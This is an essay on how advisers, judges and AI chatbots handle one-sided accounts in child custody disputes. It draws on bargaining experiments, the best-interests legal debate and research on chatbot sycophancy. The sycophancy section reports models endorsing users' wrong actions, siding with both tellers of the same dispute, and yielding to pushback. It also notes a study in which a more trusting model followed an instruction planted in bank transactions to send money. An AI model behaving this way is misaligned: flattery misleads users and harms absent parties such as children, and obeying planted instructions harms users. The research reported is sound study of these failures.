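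The 216 participants, all students in Tilburg, played six or nine rounds with changing partners. When the responder could see the whole proposal, the split in later rounds was about 70 points for the proposer (58%), 40 for the responder (33%) and 10 for the dummy (8%).

Güth and van Damme also varied what responders could see. When responders saw only their own share, they still got about a third, while the dummy's share fell close to the minimum of 5. When responders saw only the dummy's share, proposers gave the dummy more and the responder very little, apparently because a decent offer to the dummy made the whole proposal look generous. Experienced responders never rejected a proposal purely because it treated the dummy badly.

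An adviser who can't see how a plan affects the child can't object to it, and one who can see may still not think an objection is worth it. A parent can also use a statement full of concern for the child to make the rest of a proposal look fair.

The neglect seems to grow with practice. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, notes that players in this game mostly agreed on equal thirds in the early rounds, before proposers learned to use their advantage. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, describe two similar experiments that varied what the dummy would get after a rejection, and responders didn't care about the dummy's payment there either. In their own game, which had two active responders, about half did take account of the other responder's share. Some rejected offers that gave the other too little, and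 others rejected offers that gave the other too much.

Schwaninger's experiment is closer to two parents settling privately. Two players bargained over how to divide money between themselves and a powerless third player, exchanging offers freely but not talking. Most agreements gave the third player either nothing or exactly a third of the money. When the third player got something, the two bargainers kept equal amounts in 94% of cases, so many were willing to give, but not more than the other bargainer gave.

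The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model fits this behaviour well. In a three-player game, each bargainer loses β/2 units of satisfaction for every unit by which they are ahead of another player, and at least as much for every unit by which they are behind. A bargainer deciding alone would choose equal thirds if their β were above 2/3. When two bargainers with β₁ and β₂ must agree, Schwaninger's solution gives the third player nothing if β₁ + β₂ ≤ 1 + 0.75β₁β₂, and a full third only if β₁ + β₂ ≥ 4/3.

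Suppose one bargainer has β = 0.9 and the other is selfish, with β = 0. Their sum is below 1, so the third player gets nothing, even though the first bargainer would happily have split the money three ways. The second bargainer needs a β of about 0.31 for the third player to get anything and about 0.43 for them to get a full third.

Students dividing small sums with strangers are a poor guide to how much parents care about their children, so these shares should not be applied to custody. But the pattern in Schwaninger's game might still apply. A parent may be willing to give up weekends for the child's sake as long as the other parent gives something up too. An adviser who convinces them that the other parent is taking advantage could lead them to withdraw a concession that would have benefited the child.

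### How often chatbots take the user's side

The largest comparison of chatbots with human advisers is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts in three sets and measured how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 ordinary advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had voted that the poster was. They endorsed the act in 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as deception.

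The main result is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This probably means 49 percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Reddit verdicts are a limited moral benchmark because they come from one online community and probably reflect American norms. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgements from paid online workers, which helps with the first problem but not much with the second. The verdicts are also about blame, and a parent can be blameless in a quarrel and still propose something bad for the child.

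The Reddit voters also heard only one side, which is a more awkward limit for custody cases. They could agree that a poster was wrong only when the poster's own account showed it, so the sample is full of people who were fairly candid or didn't realise how they sounded. It can show that models accept a weak excuse. But it contains few cases where the poster left out the damaging fact, and the voters would have been fooled in those too.

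The figures are lower in real conversations. In the study of personal guidance described earlier, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, such as Claude giving way under pressure or overpraising the user's idea. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall but 25% of those about relationships. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account.

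The 25% and the 51% are compatible because the Reddit sample contains only posters whom voters had found at fault. Many of Claude's users were presumably in the right, or were asking about something where nobody was to blame.

Anthropic also found that people pushed back against Claude's view in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. A parent who answers a doubtful reply with six more paragraphs about the other parent's failings is therefore more likely to get agreement, even though Claude has still heard only one parent's account.

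The company then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that included this kind of pressure. In a test that began with real conversations where earlier models had given in, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training. The problem remains. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern life advice, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their assistants can inflame tensions with overly categorical advice.

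### What agreement does to the user

A sycophantic reply does little harm to anyone else if the user ignores it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether users ignore such replies. Their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version in *Science* added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The results below come from that version.

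In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, where voters had judged their side to be at fault. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm or to disapprove. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

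| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Compared with the disapproving reply, the affirming reply reduced willingness to repair by an estimated 28%, 21% and 10%. The smallest effect was for people's own conflicts, about which they presumably already had firm opinions. These conflicts are also the most like a custody dispute.

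The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more willing to apologise, rather than affirming replies making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because readers often took one as approval. If that also happens outside the laboratory, an assistant that drafts a parent's relocation letter without comment may leave the parent thinking the plan is fine.

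A friendlier tone did not significantly change either rating, nor did telling participants that the reply came from an AI. In the experiment that varied the stated author, affirming replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the adviser again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

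In an exploratory analysis, the affirming replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. This may explain why people who read them were less willing to make amends, but the study didn't test that by varying only whether the replies mentioned the other person. It is also hard to tell people they treated someone badly without mentioning that person, so the difference could partly be a side effect of the disapproval in the non-affirming replies.

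Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a disapproving reply and 50% after an affirming one. In most quarrels between friends, an apology or admission of fault is probably better. In a custody case, the parent's solicitor might disagree, since the other side could show an admission to the judge. If the other parent has been violent, repairing the relationship may be the wrong aim. Willingness to repair a relationship is a reasonable sign of less conflict, but it doesn't measure the child's welfare.

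### The same dispute told by both sides

Comparing a model's judgments with those of Reddit voters requires some trust in the voters. A later version of ELEPHANT includes a *perspective-flip test* that relies less on them. The test takes a dispute in which the voters sided with the person posting, rewrites it from the other person's point of view, and gives the model both versions in separate conversations. If the model finds the narrator not at fault in both, it has sided with both people in the same dispute.

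Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, give the example of a 15-year-old who asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. The model found neither asker at fault. The events are nearly identical, but each version makes the person asking sound reasonable.

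The test keeps the facts roughly constant, so it measures the effect of who tells the story and how. In real disputes the two parents would also mention different facts, so an adviser could reasonably support each of them based on what it had heard and still give the family contradictory advice. The test therefore misses much of the one-sidedness that matters in custody. It also requires a one-word verdict, with no option for disputes in which neither person did anything wrong, which may be the case when two decent parents disagree about a move.

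Suppose an auditor runs the test on 100 disputes. The model backs both tellers in 40, only the first teller in 45, only the second in 10, and neither in 5.

| | Backs second teller | Doesn't back second teller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs first teller | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Doesn't back first teller | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

An auditor who tested only the first tellers would find that the model supported 85% of them. If those tellers were in the right, as the voters thought, the model would look fairly accurate. But in 40 of those 85 disputes (47%), it would also have supported the opponent. Testing second tellers from a different set of similar disputes would show that the model supported 50% of them, but the number of contradictions could still be anywhere from 35 to 50. To count the contradictions, the auditor has to test both sides of the same dispute.

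By the same numbers, a user learns little from the model's support. If the first teller is in the right in every dispute, the model backs 85% of people who are right and 50% of people who are wrong. A user who starts with an even chance of being right then has a 63% chance after getting the model's backing (85 out of 135) and a 23% chance after not getting it (15 out of 65). Criticism from a model that usually agrees is therefore better evidence than praise, although users are likely to find it more annoying. A low number of contradictions doesn't show that a model's judgments are informative either, because a model that backed nobody would have none.

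Klem and Peters used this test, along with ELEPHANT's measures of validation, indirect criticism and acceptance of framing, to check whether researchers have been testing the product the public uses. Most researchers send prompts through a developer interface, which gives fairly direct access to the model. The public uses a website or app, where the company may add instructions, safety filters and memory. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through a developer interface.

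They collected 57,000 responses from four models. Each model received 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 pairs of flipped disputes, once through the developer interface and three times through the consumer one. Three of the models also went through the developer interface again on a setting that reduces randomness. Pooling all four kinds of social sycophancy gives these rates:

| Model | Consumer interface | Developer interface |
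|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

On the perspective-flip test alone, ChatGPT took both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in the consumer interface than through developer access. DeepSeek did so less often in the consumer interface, at 43.0% compared with 82.3% through developer access. An audit using only developer access would therefore have overstated ChatGPT's consistency for ordinary users and greatly understated DeepSeek's. ChatGPT was also 29.9 points more likely to accept the user's framing in the consumer interface, which is probably the more relevant result for a parent who has already decided that the other parent is the problem.

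Klem and Peters couldn't tell which part of the consumer products caused the differences. They also cite an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which looked only at overt praise. It found that GPT-4o gave more praise through developer access than in the consumer product, and that there was almost no difference for GPT-5. So consumer products aren't always more sycophantic.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer generations of models than the ones Klem and Peters tested. The *Science* experiments used even older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, and the first version of ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The exact rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to what a parent would get from a chatbot today. The findings on how an affirming reply affects its reader should stay valid longer, because the effect doesn't depend on which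 model wrote the reply.

### Claims the assistant can't check

When a parent asks for help with a letter and says the other parent has missed half of this year's visits, the assistant can't check the claim. It could state the claim as fact, or it could write a letter that doesn't depend on it and suggest that the parent add dates from a diary or messages, if there are any.

In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI assistants rely on users' claims that they can't verify. They built 2,000 conversations in which a user makes such a claim, and wrote two replies to each. Both replies completed the user's request, but only one relied on the claim. From these pairs they learned adjustments to the internal activity of six models that could make each model rely on users' claims more or less.

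This shows that a developer can, in principle, make an assistant less credulous without making it refuse more requests. But the experiment was about trust in general, including claims about the user's expertise and intentions, and not about accusations against an absent person. The adjustment also changed how far models trusted other material they read. In one example, a list of bank transactions contained a planted instruction to send money, and a model set to be more trusting followed it.

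Trusting the user less isn't always better for the child, either. An assistant can't check a parent's report that the other parent has hit the child, but treating it as just one side of the story could do more harm than believing too many complaints about missed visits. Such overcorrection would hurt the users with the most to fear. Some developers are working on tools that take accounts from both sides, which would help with missing facts in a way that adjusting how much an assistant trusts one user can't.

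### From the reply to the child

A one-sided reply harms a child only if the parent who receives it believes it and acts on it, the other parent responds, and the child's life gets worse as a result. These studies cover only the beginning of that sequence. Klem and Peters measured replies. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and letters right after one conversation, and they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. Anthropic had only transcripts, so it couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. The bargaining experiments measured shares of small sums of money.

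None of the experiments followed the other person in the dispute or measured any effect on a child. The effect could be smaller than the experiments suggest, since most people with a legal problem who use a chatbot also consult someone else. It could also be larger, because the experiments tested a single session and a parent may return to the same assistant every evening for months. In some families it could even be good for the child, if the support helps a frightened parent leave.

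To test this directly, researchers would recruit separating parents before they settled, randomly assign them to assistants that differ in how readily they take the user's side, and follow the families for a year or more. They would need to record how much the parents fought, how much time the child spent with each parent, and how the child was doing at school and at home. They would also need to ask both parents, since asking only the user would again leave out the other parent's side.

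## Estimating what is best for someone who is not there

Hearing from both parents would correct much of the bias in a single account, but an adviser would still have to work out which arrangement is better for the child. Judges in custody cases have far more information than one parent's adviser, yet legal scholars have argued for fifty years that even judges often can't answer this question.

### Custody as a decision problem

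Most critics of the best-interests standard start from an argument by Mnookin (1975), in *Child-Custody Adjudication*. Four years before he and Kornhauser wrote about divorce bargaining, Robert Mnookin treated the judge's task as a problem of rational choice. To find the best arrangement for a particular child, a judge would have to:

1. List the possible arrangements.
2. Predict the outcomes that each could have for the child.
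3. Estimate the probability of each outcome.
4. Give each outcome a value, so that very different outcomes can go on one scale.

The judge would then multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each arrangement, and choose the arrangement with the highest total. In *Child Custody Revisited* (2014), which looks back at the earlier article, Mnookin explained that this requires a lot of information, an ability to predict, and a source for the values. He argued that nobody can make confident long-term predictions in most custody cases, and that society doesn't agree on the values. This leads to *indeterminacy*, which means that the standard doesn't pick out one answer.

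In the relocation case, the judge may not even know which outcomes to compare. If the judge refuses permission, the parent might turn down the job, or might take it and leave the child with the other parent. These are very different futures for the child, and the parent has a reason not to say which they would choose, because admitting that they would stay makes it easier for the judge to refuse. Emery (2008) describes a couple in a similar position. The mother tells the father that he can move to the West Coast but the children are staying with her, and he replies that she can stay but the children are coming with him. Emery counts relocation among the hardest issues in custody litigation, partly because the parents' liberty is at stake too.

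Predicting the outcomes is harder, though researchers know something about how children fare on average after a separation. According to Scientific American, children do better when they see little conflict between the adults, there is enough money, and they get on well with both parents. It makes little difference whether they live mainly with their mother or their father, and family relationships matter more than the exact schedule. According to Buchanan (2008), money affects children through family stress, the time parents have for them, the quality of parenting and basic material needs.

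In the relocation case, these findings suggest both benefits and harms for the child. A better-paid job could reduce stress at home, but longer hours could leave the parent with less time, and the distance will probably strain the child's relationship with the other parent. The averages don't show which effect would be larger for this eight-year-old. Mnookin noted in 1975 that there were many competing theories of human behaviour and no consensus that any was correct, and in 2014 he wrote that this was still true.

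Small errors in the probabilities also compound. Suppose the move works out only if three independent things happen: the child settles at the new school, the job lasts and the other parent keeps up the visits. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is about 51%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 73%. Few people could say with any confidence whether an eight-year-old has an 80% or a 90% chance of settling at a school the child has never seen.

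### The relocation case in numbers

Suppose staying is certain to be worth 55 to the child, on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving is worth 70 if it goes well, which has probability p, and 30 if it goes badly. The expected value of moving is 70p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 40p, so moving is better only if p is above 0.625. An expert who studies the family and puts p between 0.5 and 0.75 has narrowed the range a good deal but still can't tell which option is better, because the expected value of moving then runs from 50 to 60.

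Suppose a second judge accepts the same facts and probabilities but values the good outcome at 90. This judge thinks that a better school and a less anxious parent matter a great deal, and that a child can stay close to a parent through alternate weekends and holidays. The expected value of moving becomes 30 + 60p, and the threshold for p falls to about 0.42, so moving is now the better choice across the expert's whole range.

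| Probability that the move goes well | Staying | Moving, good outcome worth 70 | Moving, good outcome worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.625 | 55 | 55 | 67.5 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 60 | 75 |

The first judge has a prediction problem, and better research or a longer investigation might narrow the range for p enough to settle the matter. The two judges also disagree about values, and no study of children could show whether the good outcome is worth 70 or 90.

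Lists of factors like the one in the Children Act don't settle the disagreement. Mnookin cites the law professor Katharine Bartlett's finding that American lists cover everything that might be relevant and that most of the factors are open-ended. A list can remind the second judge to consider the lost weekly visits, but the judge still has to decide how much weight to give them.

The same uncertainty affects an adviser weighing the child's loss against the parent's gain. The earlier calculations treated the child's loss from the move as a known 6. With a good outcome worth 70, a loss of 6 means that p is 0.475. An adviser who thinks p is 0.75 would calculate a gain of 5, and giving the child's interests more weight would then strengthen the case for the move. Two advisers who care equally about the child can therefore give opposite advice.

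Mnookin never thought judges made calculations like this. He worried that a standard with no clear answer would leave them to rely on intuition. In 2014 he described this using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He also cited an Iowa appeal court's remark that trial judges often come away with a "gut feeling" that one parent is a better fit. Judges who decide this way can treat similar families differently, and a parent can't challenge a prediction the judge never stated.

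### Elster on the cost of finding out

In *Solomonic Judgments* (1987), the social theorist Jon Elster raised three objections to the best-interests standard: it is indeterminate, it is unfair to parents, and the inquiry itself harms the child.

Investigating a child's best interests means investigating the child's family. This can take months, during which strangers may question the child about home while the parents collect evidence against each other. Scott and Emery (2014), in *Gender Politics and Child Custody*, cite Elster on the serious harm this litigation does to children. They add that the best-interests standard gives parents a reason to prove each other's failings, which makes it harder for them to cooperate afterwards. Guggenheim (1994), in *The Best Interests of the Child*, calls it a paradox that using the standard often produces results against the particular child's interests.

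The relocation case illustrates when an inquiry does the child more good than harm. Suppose p is 0.6. Without further information, the child should stay, for a value of 55. If an investigation could reveal for certain whether the move would go well, the child would move in 60% of cases and stay in the rest, for an average of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 55 = 64. Perfect information would then be worth 9 points to the child. But if the investigator is right only 70% of the time, whether the move would go well or badly, the average is 58.3 and the information is worth only 3.3 points. A fight that harms the child by more than 3.3 points leaves the child worse off, even though it improves the decision.

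Some experimental evidence suggests that the process matters to families. Scott and Emery describe a study in which Emery, a psychologist, and other researchers randomly assigned 71 mostly low-income families with a custody dispute to mediation or the usual adversarial process. About 11% of the mediation group ended up in front of a judge, compared with 72% of the other group. Twelve years after the divorce, resident parents in the mediation group reported more cooperation and involvement from the other parent. The study was small, and its results don't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding an inquiry and how much from having a good mediator.

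Elster's fairness objection is that if only the child's interests matter, the smallest expected gain to the child justifies any loss to a parent. In the relocation case, if p is 0.65, moving is worth 56 to the child and staying is worth 55, so the other parent would lose the weekly visits for a gain of one point. If p were 0.6, moving would be worth 54, and the moving parent might have to give up the job so that the child could gain one point by staying.

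Parents who live together don't face this test and can move 400 km for work without persuading anyone that the move is best for their child. Mnookin quotes a similar point from Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in a 2013 adoption case that "parents have their rights, no less than children do". A defender of the standard could reply that separated parents have equal rights and want incompatible things, so a judge needs some other reason to choose between them. That seems right, but it only supports using the child's interests to break a tie. It doesn't show that a one-point difference for the child should outweigh a very large difference between the parents' losses.

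### What a court can't check

Mnookin's argument is mostly about the difficulty of predicting the future. Scott and Emery argue that judges also have trouble establishing what is happening in the family now.

Family life is private. A parent may know from years of watching that the other takes little interest in the child, but this is very hard to prove to a stranger unless it is extreme. The parents may also honestly remember the same evening differently. Young children can be unreliable witnesses, and asking a child of any age for evidence risks putting them in the middle of the dispute.

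The standard also makes the quality of each parent's care relevant, which is harder to prove than the amount. A school register can show who collected the child on Tuesdays, but not who the child would go to after a nightmare. Evidence from the middle of a separation is especially misleading, because parents and children under that much stress may not behave as they did a year earlier or will a year later.

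Finally, the judge has to compare things that have no common scale. Scott and Emery give the example of one parent who claims a closer bond with the child and another who claims to be more emotionally stable. Suppose the judge scores the first parent 8 for the bond and 5 for stability, and the second parent 6 and 8. The first parent wins only if the bond counts for more than 60% of the total. Custody statutes rarely set that percentage, so the judge has to rely on personal values.

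### What custody evaluators can add

In custody disputes, judges often ask a psychologist or other mental health professional to evaluate the family. The evaluator usually interviews the parents and the child, watches them together, gives them psychological tests, and may read medical records or talk to teachers. Judges tend to follow the evaluator's recommendation. Scott and Emery cite a survey in which 84% of judges and 86% of lawyers wanted evaluators to recommend a specific custody arrangement.

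Evaluators can report what they see, and they can diagnose established conditions such as depression or a serious drug problem. Scott and Emery think most of what evaluators add beyond this has little scientific support. They borrow an example from Timothy Tippins and Jeffrey Wittman, who criticised custody recommendations in 2005. An evaluator sees a child clinging to the mother's leg and concludes that the child fears separation from her. The evaluator then predicts that long separations would cause distress, and recommends that the child live with the mother and not stay overnight with the father. The evaluator observed only the clinging, and the child might have clung because they were tired or frightened of the evaluator.

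Psychological tests add little support to these inferences. Some, such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, are valid measures of other things but have little use in deciding custody. Others, such as the Rorschach inkblot test, have little or no demonstrated validity for this purpose. Professional training also does little to help people detect lies, so an evaluator who has to choose between two parents' accounts of an argument may do no better than the judge.

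The worst example in Scott and Emery's article is parental alienation syndrome, a supposed disorder in which one parent turns the child against the other. The psychiatrist Richard Gardner proposed it in the 1980s, relying almost entirely on interviews with clients who said they were victims of it. He used no statistical analysis, and nobody replicated the work. Some parents try to turn their children against the other parent, but a child can also reject a parent because of that parent's own behaviour, or side with one parent to cope with the crisis. Even so, experienced evaluators in one survey ranked alienation as the second most important factor in a custody decision, behind only a parent's active alcoholism.

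In most other kinds of case, American judges screen scientific evidence for reliability before admitting it. Scott and Emery say that judges seldom do this with custody evaluations, perhaps because the court itself appointed the expert. The evaluations also affect families who never reach a hearing, because courts often give both parents the report beforehand and many parents then settle on its terms. Mnookin cites Emery and Emery (2014) on this practice. They share Mnookin and Kornhauser's view that parents know their own children better than courts do.

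In 2005, Robert Emery had already criticised the tests used in custody evaluations, in an article with Randy Otto and William O'Donohue. *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard*, an editorial published with the article in Psychological Science in the Public Interest, praised their analysis as clear and hard-hitting. It noted that the three psychologists started from the premises that children do better with less parental conflict and with a good relationship with at least one parent, preferably both. Critics of evaluations therefore accept some general findings about children, but doubt that an evaluator can use them to determine the right schedule for a particular family.

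### Do decision-makers agree?

The most direct test of indeterminacy would be to give the same case file to several judges or evaluators and compare their answers. Judges usually follow evaluators' recommendations, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because the judge has read the evaluator's report. Two evaluators would have to work separately, and the researcher would have to allow for agreement by chance. If each recommends in 80% of relocation cases that the child stay, they will agree 68% of the time even if both ignore the facts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

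The critics' evidence is less direct. Tippins and Wittman judged scholarly support for an empirical basis for custody recommendations "scant to nonexistent". Scott and Emery point out that evaluators disagree about basic questions, such as whether babies and toddlers should spend nights away from their main carer. According to Law and Contemporary Problems' *Abstracts and Papers*, Bartlett studied statutes and recent cases and concluded that judges applying the standard will keep reaching subjective and inconsistent results unless the law gives priority to past care.

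Case law can show judges giving inconsistent reasons, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would disagree about the same family, because each reported case involves a different family. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that decisions were good for children, since evaluators who all believed in parental alienation syndrome might agree nearly all the time.

Outcomes can also follow a pattern even though the standard doesn't determine them. In a statewide survey of family lawyers cited by Scott and Emery, 70% thought judges were biased against fathers and 5% thought they were biased against mothers. Mnookin doubts that a different legal standard would greatly change who looks after children after a divorce, because that mostly depends on who looked after them before. A solicitor might therefore predict a judge's decision quite well without any idea whether it will be good for the child.

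### Why the standard survives

Scott and Emery call the survival of the best-interests standard a puzzle, since scholars have criticised it almost unanimously. Their first explanation is that legislators make enemies by voting for any clear rule, whereas hardly anyone objects to a law in favour of children's best interests. American fathers' groups have lobbied since the 1970s for laws that would make equal time the norm, and women's groups and domestic violence organisations have opposed those laws. Women's groups would prefer a rule favouring whichever parent did most of the care, which fathers' groups can be expected to resist.

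In California, a 2005 bill for equal parenting time failed after women's groups, judges' organisations and the family lawyers' section of the state bar opposed it. In 1989, the Minnesota legislature abolished the state supreme court's rule favouring the main carer and restored the best-interests standard.

Their second explanation is that judges trust evaluators too much. A judge who had to decide alone whether a bond matters more than stability might complain that the task was impossible, but a report that ends with a recommendation makes it look manageable.

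The politics can explain why legislators keep the standard, but they explain less convincingly why judges and lawyers support it, since neither group has an obvious reason to side with mothers or fathers. Judges and lawyers may like having discretion, as Scott and Emery suggest. They may also have seen enough unusual families to distrust simple rules.

### The case for the standard

Newman (2003), in *Defining 'Best Interest'*, points out that judges have to use some standard when two parents have equal claims, and doing what is best for the child seems a reasonable one. Newman concedes that the phrase "best interest" has no content of its own, but says that the criteria courts have developed make its application modestly predictable.

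A judge can also use the standard to reject clearly bad options, as Mnookin accepted from the start. If one home exposes the child to a substantial risk of serious harm in the near future and the other doesn't, the judge needs no long-term forecast or theory of the good life. In the relocation example, a plan worth between 20 and 40 is worse than staying, which is worth 55, whatever the probabilities are. But Mnookin thought a case was easy only if there was just one claimant whom the child knew well and whose conduct didn't endanger the child. Most disputes between two decent parents involve two such claimants, so they aren't easy by that test.

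Another argument for the best-interests standard is that it keeps attention on the child. Earlier rules favoured fathers, then whichever parent was not at fault for the divorce, and then mothers. A judge who applied the fault rule could take custody away from an unfaithful parent without asking how well that parent looked after the child. Under the best-interests standard, infidelity matters only if it affects the child. A judge with strong feelings about infidelity can still find that it does, but has to give a reason that concerns the child.

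Judges seem to be most persuaded by the argument that families differ too much for rules. Schneider (1991), in *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, describes discretion as the law's ordinary solution when it is hard to write rules that will guide judges accurately. A judge can consider facts that a legislature can't foresee, such as that a child's only close friend is a half-sibling or that a grandparent provides most of the care. Scott and Emery reply that this works only if judges can choose, check and weigh the relevant facts, and they doubt that judges can. Their reply seems stronger for emotional bonds than for the existence of a half-sibling, which is easy to prove.

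A defender could also say that indeterminacy is less harmful than it sounds. If p is between 0.5 and 0.75 and the good outcome is worth 70, the wrong choice leaves the child at most 5 points worse off on average. The hardest cases are often those in which the options are about equally good, so a judge who guesses does limited damage. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an indeterminate decision must be a terrible one, but it doesn't answer Elster. If the options are that close, it is harder to justify putting the child through months of conflict to choose between them. The reply also depends on 70, 55 and 30 being the right values, and choosing those values is the other half of Mnookin's problem.

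In 2014, Mnookin concluded that both halves of his argument still stood, and he noted that none of the contributors to a symposium on the 1975 article had disputed them. But he stressed that the consequences depend on the court's purpose. A vague standard gives officials too much power when the state wants to remove a child from a family, but when two parents can't agree, the state is offering them a way to end a dispute, and somebody has to decide. He still thought the standard too vague for private disputes, because it gives judges discretion that nobody can effectively review and may encourage parents to litigate. Like Scott and Emery, he would replace it with a rule based on how the parents shared the care before they separated.

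### What carries over to one parent's assistant

An AI assistant with only one parent's account has much less information than a judge or an evaluator. If a careful evaluator can narrow p only to between 0.5 and 0.75, the assistant's range might be 0.3 to 0.9. The expected value of moving then runs from 42 to 66 if the good outcome is worth 70, and from 48 to 84 if it is worth 90. Staying is worth 55, which falls within both ranges, so even agreeing on the values would no longer settle the question. Asking the user more questions could narrow the range, since parents know their children well, but the assistant would still lack whatever only the other parent knows.

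Scott and Emery's criticism of evaluators applies almost in full to the assistant. If a psychologist who has interviewed the whole family can't justify recommending a particular division of the child's time, an assistant that has read six paragraphs from one parent can't either. It also can't tell from one parent's description whether the other has a personality disorder, or whether a child who doesn't want to visit has been alienated. It can explain what research has found about children on average, such as the harm that conflict between parents does, as long as it doesn't present an average as a forecast for this child.

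The disagreement about values is no worse for an assistant than for a judge, and an assistant can point it out. A parent who writes that the move is obviously best for the child may be placing a high value on the new school and a low one on weekly visits. The assistant can explain this without knowing the child, and the parent will have to defend those values to the judge anyway.

Elster's warning about inquiry applies to only some ways of getting more information. Asking the user what the child does on Tuesdays does not harm the child. Advising the user to question the child about which parent they prefer, or to record the child's complaints after every visit, could do the child real harm, and the resulting evidence may not be reliable.

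The assistant doesn't need a long-term forecast to recognize serious danger, so it can take a report of violence seriously. But it can't check the report, and Mnookin's easy case depends on being able to establish the facts.

The assistant also has an advantage over the judge because it doesn't have to choose between moving and staying. It can leave that question open and look for changes to the user's plan that would help the child either way. Suppose that spending most of the summer with the other parent, plus monthly visits that the moving parent pays for, would raise the value of the bad outcome from 30 to 40 and leave the good outcome at 70. The expected value of moving rises to 40 + 30p for every p below 1, and the threshold for moving falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The assistant can recommend the change without knowing p, provided it has good reason to think that the child is safe with the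 other parent and would want the time.

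## Replacing open judgment with rules

If neither a judge nor an adviser can tell which arrangement is best for a particular child, lawmakers can choose a simpler rule that tends to serve children in general. Buss (2014), in *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?*, credits this idea to Mnookin, who wanted children's interests to guide lawmakers in writing custody law but wanted judges to guess less about each child's interests.

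Most of the proposed rules work as a *presumption*, a default answer that stands unless someone proves a reason to depart from it. They differ in how much a court has to find out and in which parent they favor at the outset.

| Rule | Default outcome | Facts a court needs | Parent who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-caretaker preference | The child lives with the parent who did most of the daily care | Which parent did more | Usually the mother |
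| Approximation | Each parent keeps roughly their past share of care | How much each parent did | Each in proportion to past care |
| Joint-custody presumption | Equal time | Whether both parents are fit and live close enough | The parent who did less before |
| Deference to agreement | Whatever the parents agree | Whether both agreed freely and the child is safe | The stronger bargainer |
| Least detrimental alternative | The child stays with a "psychological parent" | Which adults the child is attached to | The parent the child lives with now |
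| Random choice | A coin toss | Whether both parents are fit | The parent with the weaker case |

### Following past care

West Virginia's highest court adopted the primary-caretaker preference in 1981. It defined care by tasks such as making meals, bathing the child, arranging medical care and putting the child to bed. Scott and Emery prefer this kind of evidence because teachers, doctors and babysitters can often confirm it.

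The rule gives custody to the parent who did more of the care, even if the split was 51% to 49%, and leaves the other with visits. A parent who is planning to leave could raise their share by taking over the school run for a few months first, or by making it awkward for the other parent to help. When the shares are about equal, the rule gives no answer, and judges can again rely on their own assumptions. Scott and Emery cite a West Virginia task force that found courts were awarding custody to mothers in such cases.

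Elizabeth Scott proposed the approximation rule in 1992. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model laws, included a version of it in its 2002 principles on family law. Scott and Emery cite a study from 2000 in which fathers did about a third of the child care. Under the rule, a typical father would have got about a third of the child's time, though fathers may well do more child care now.

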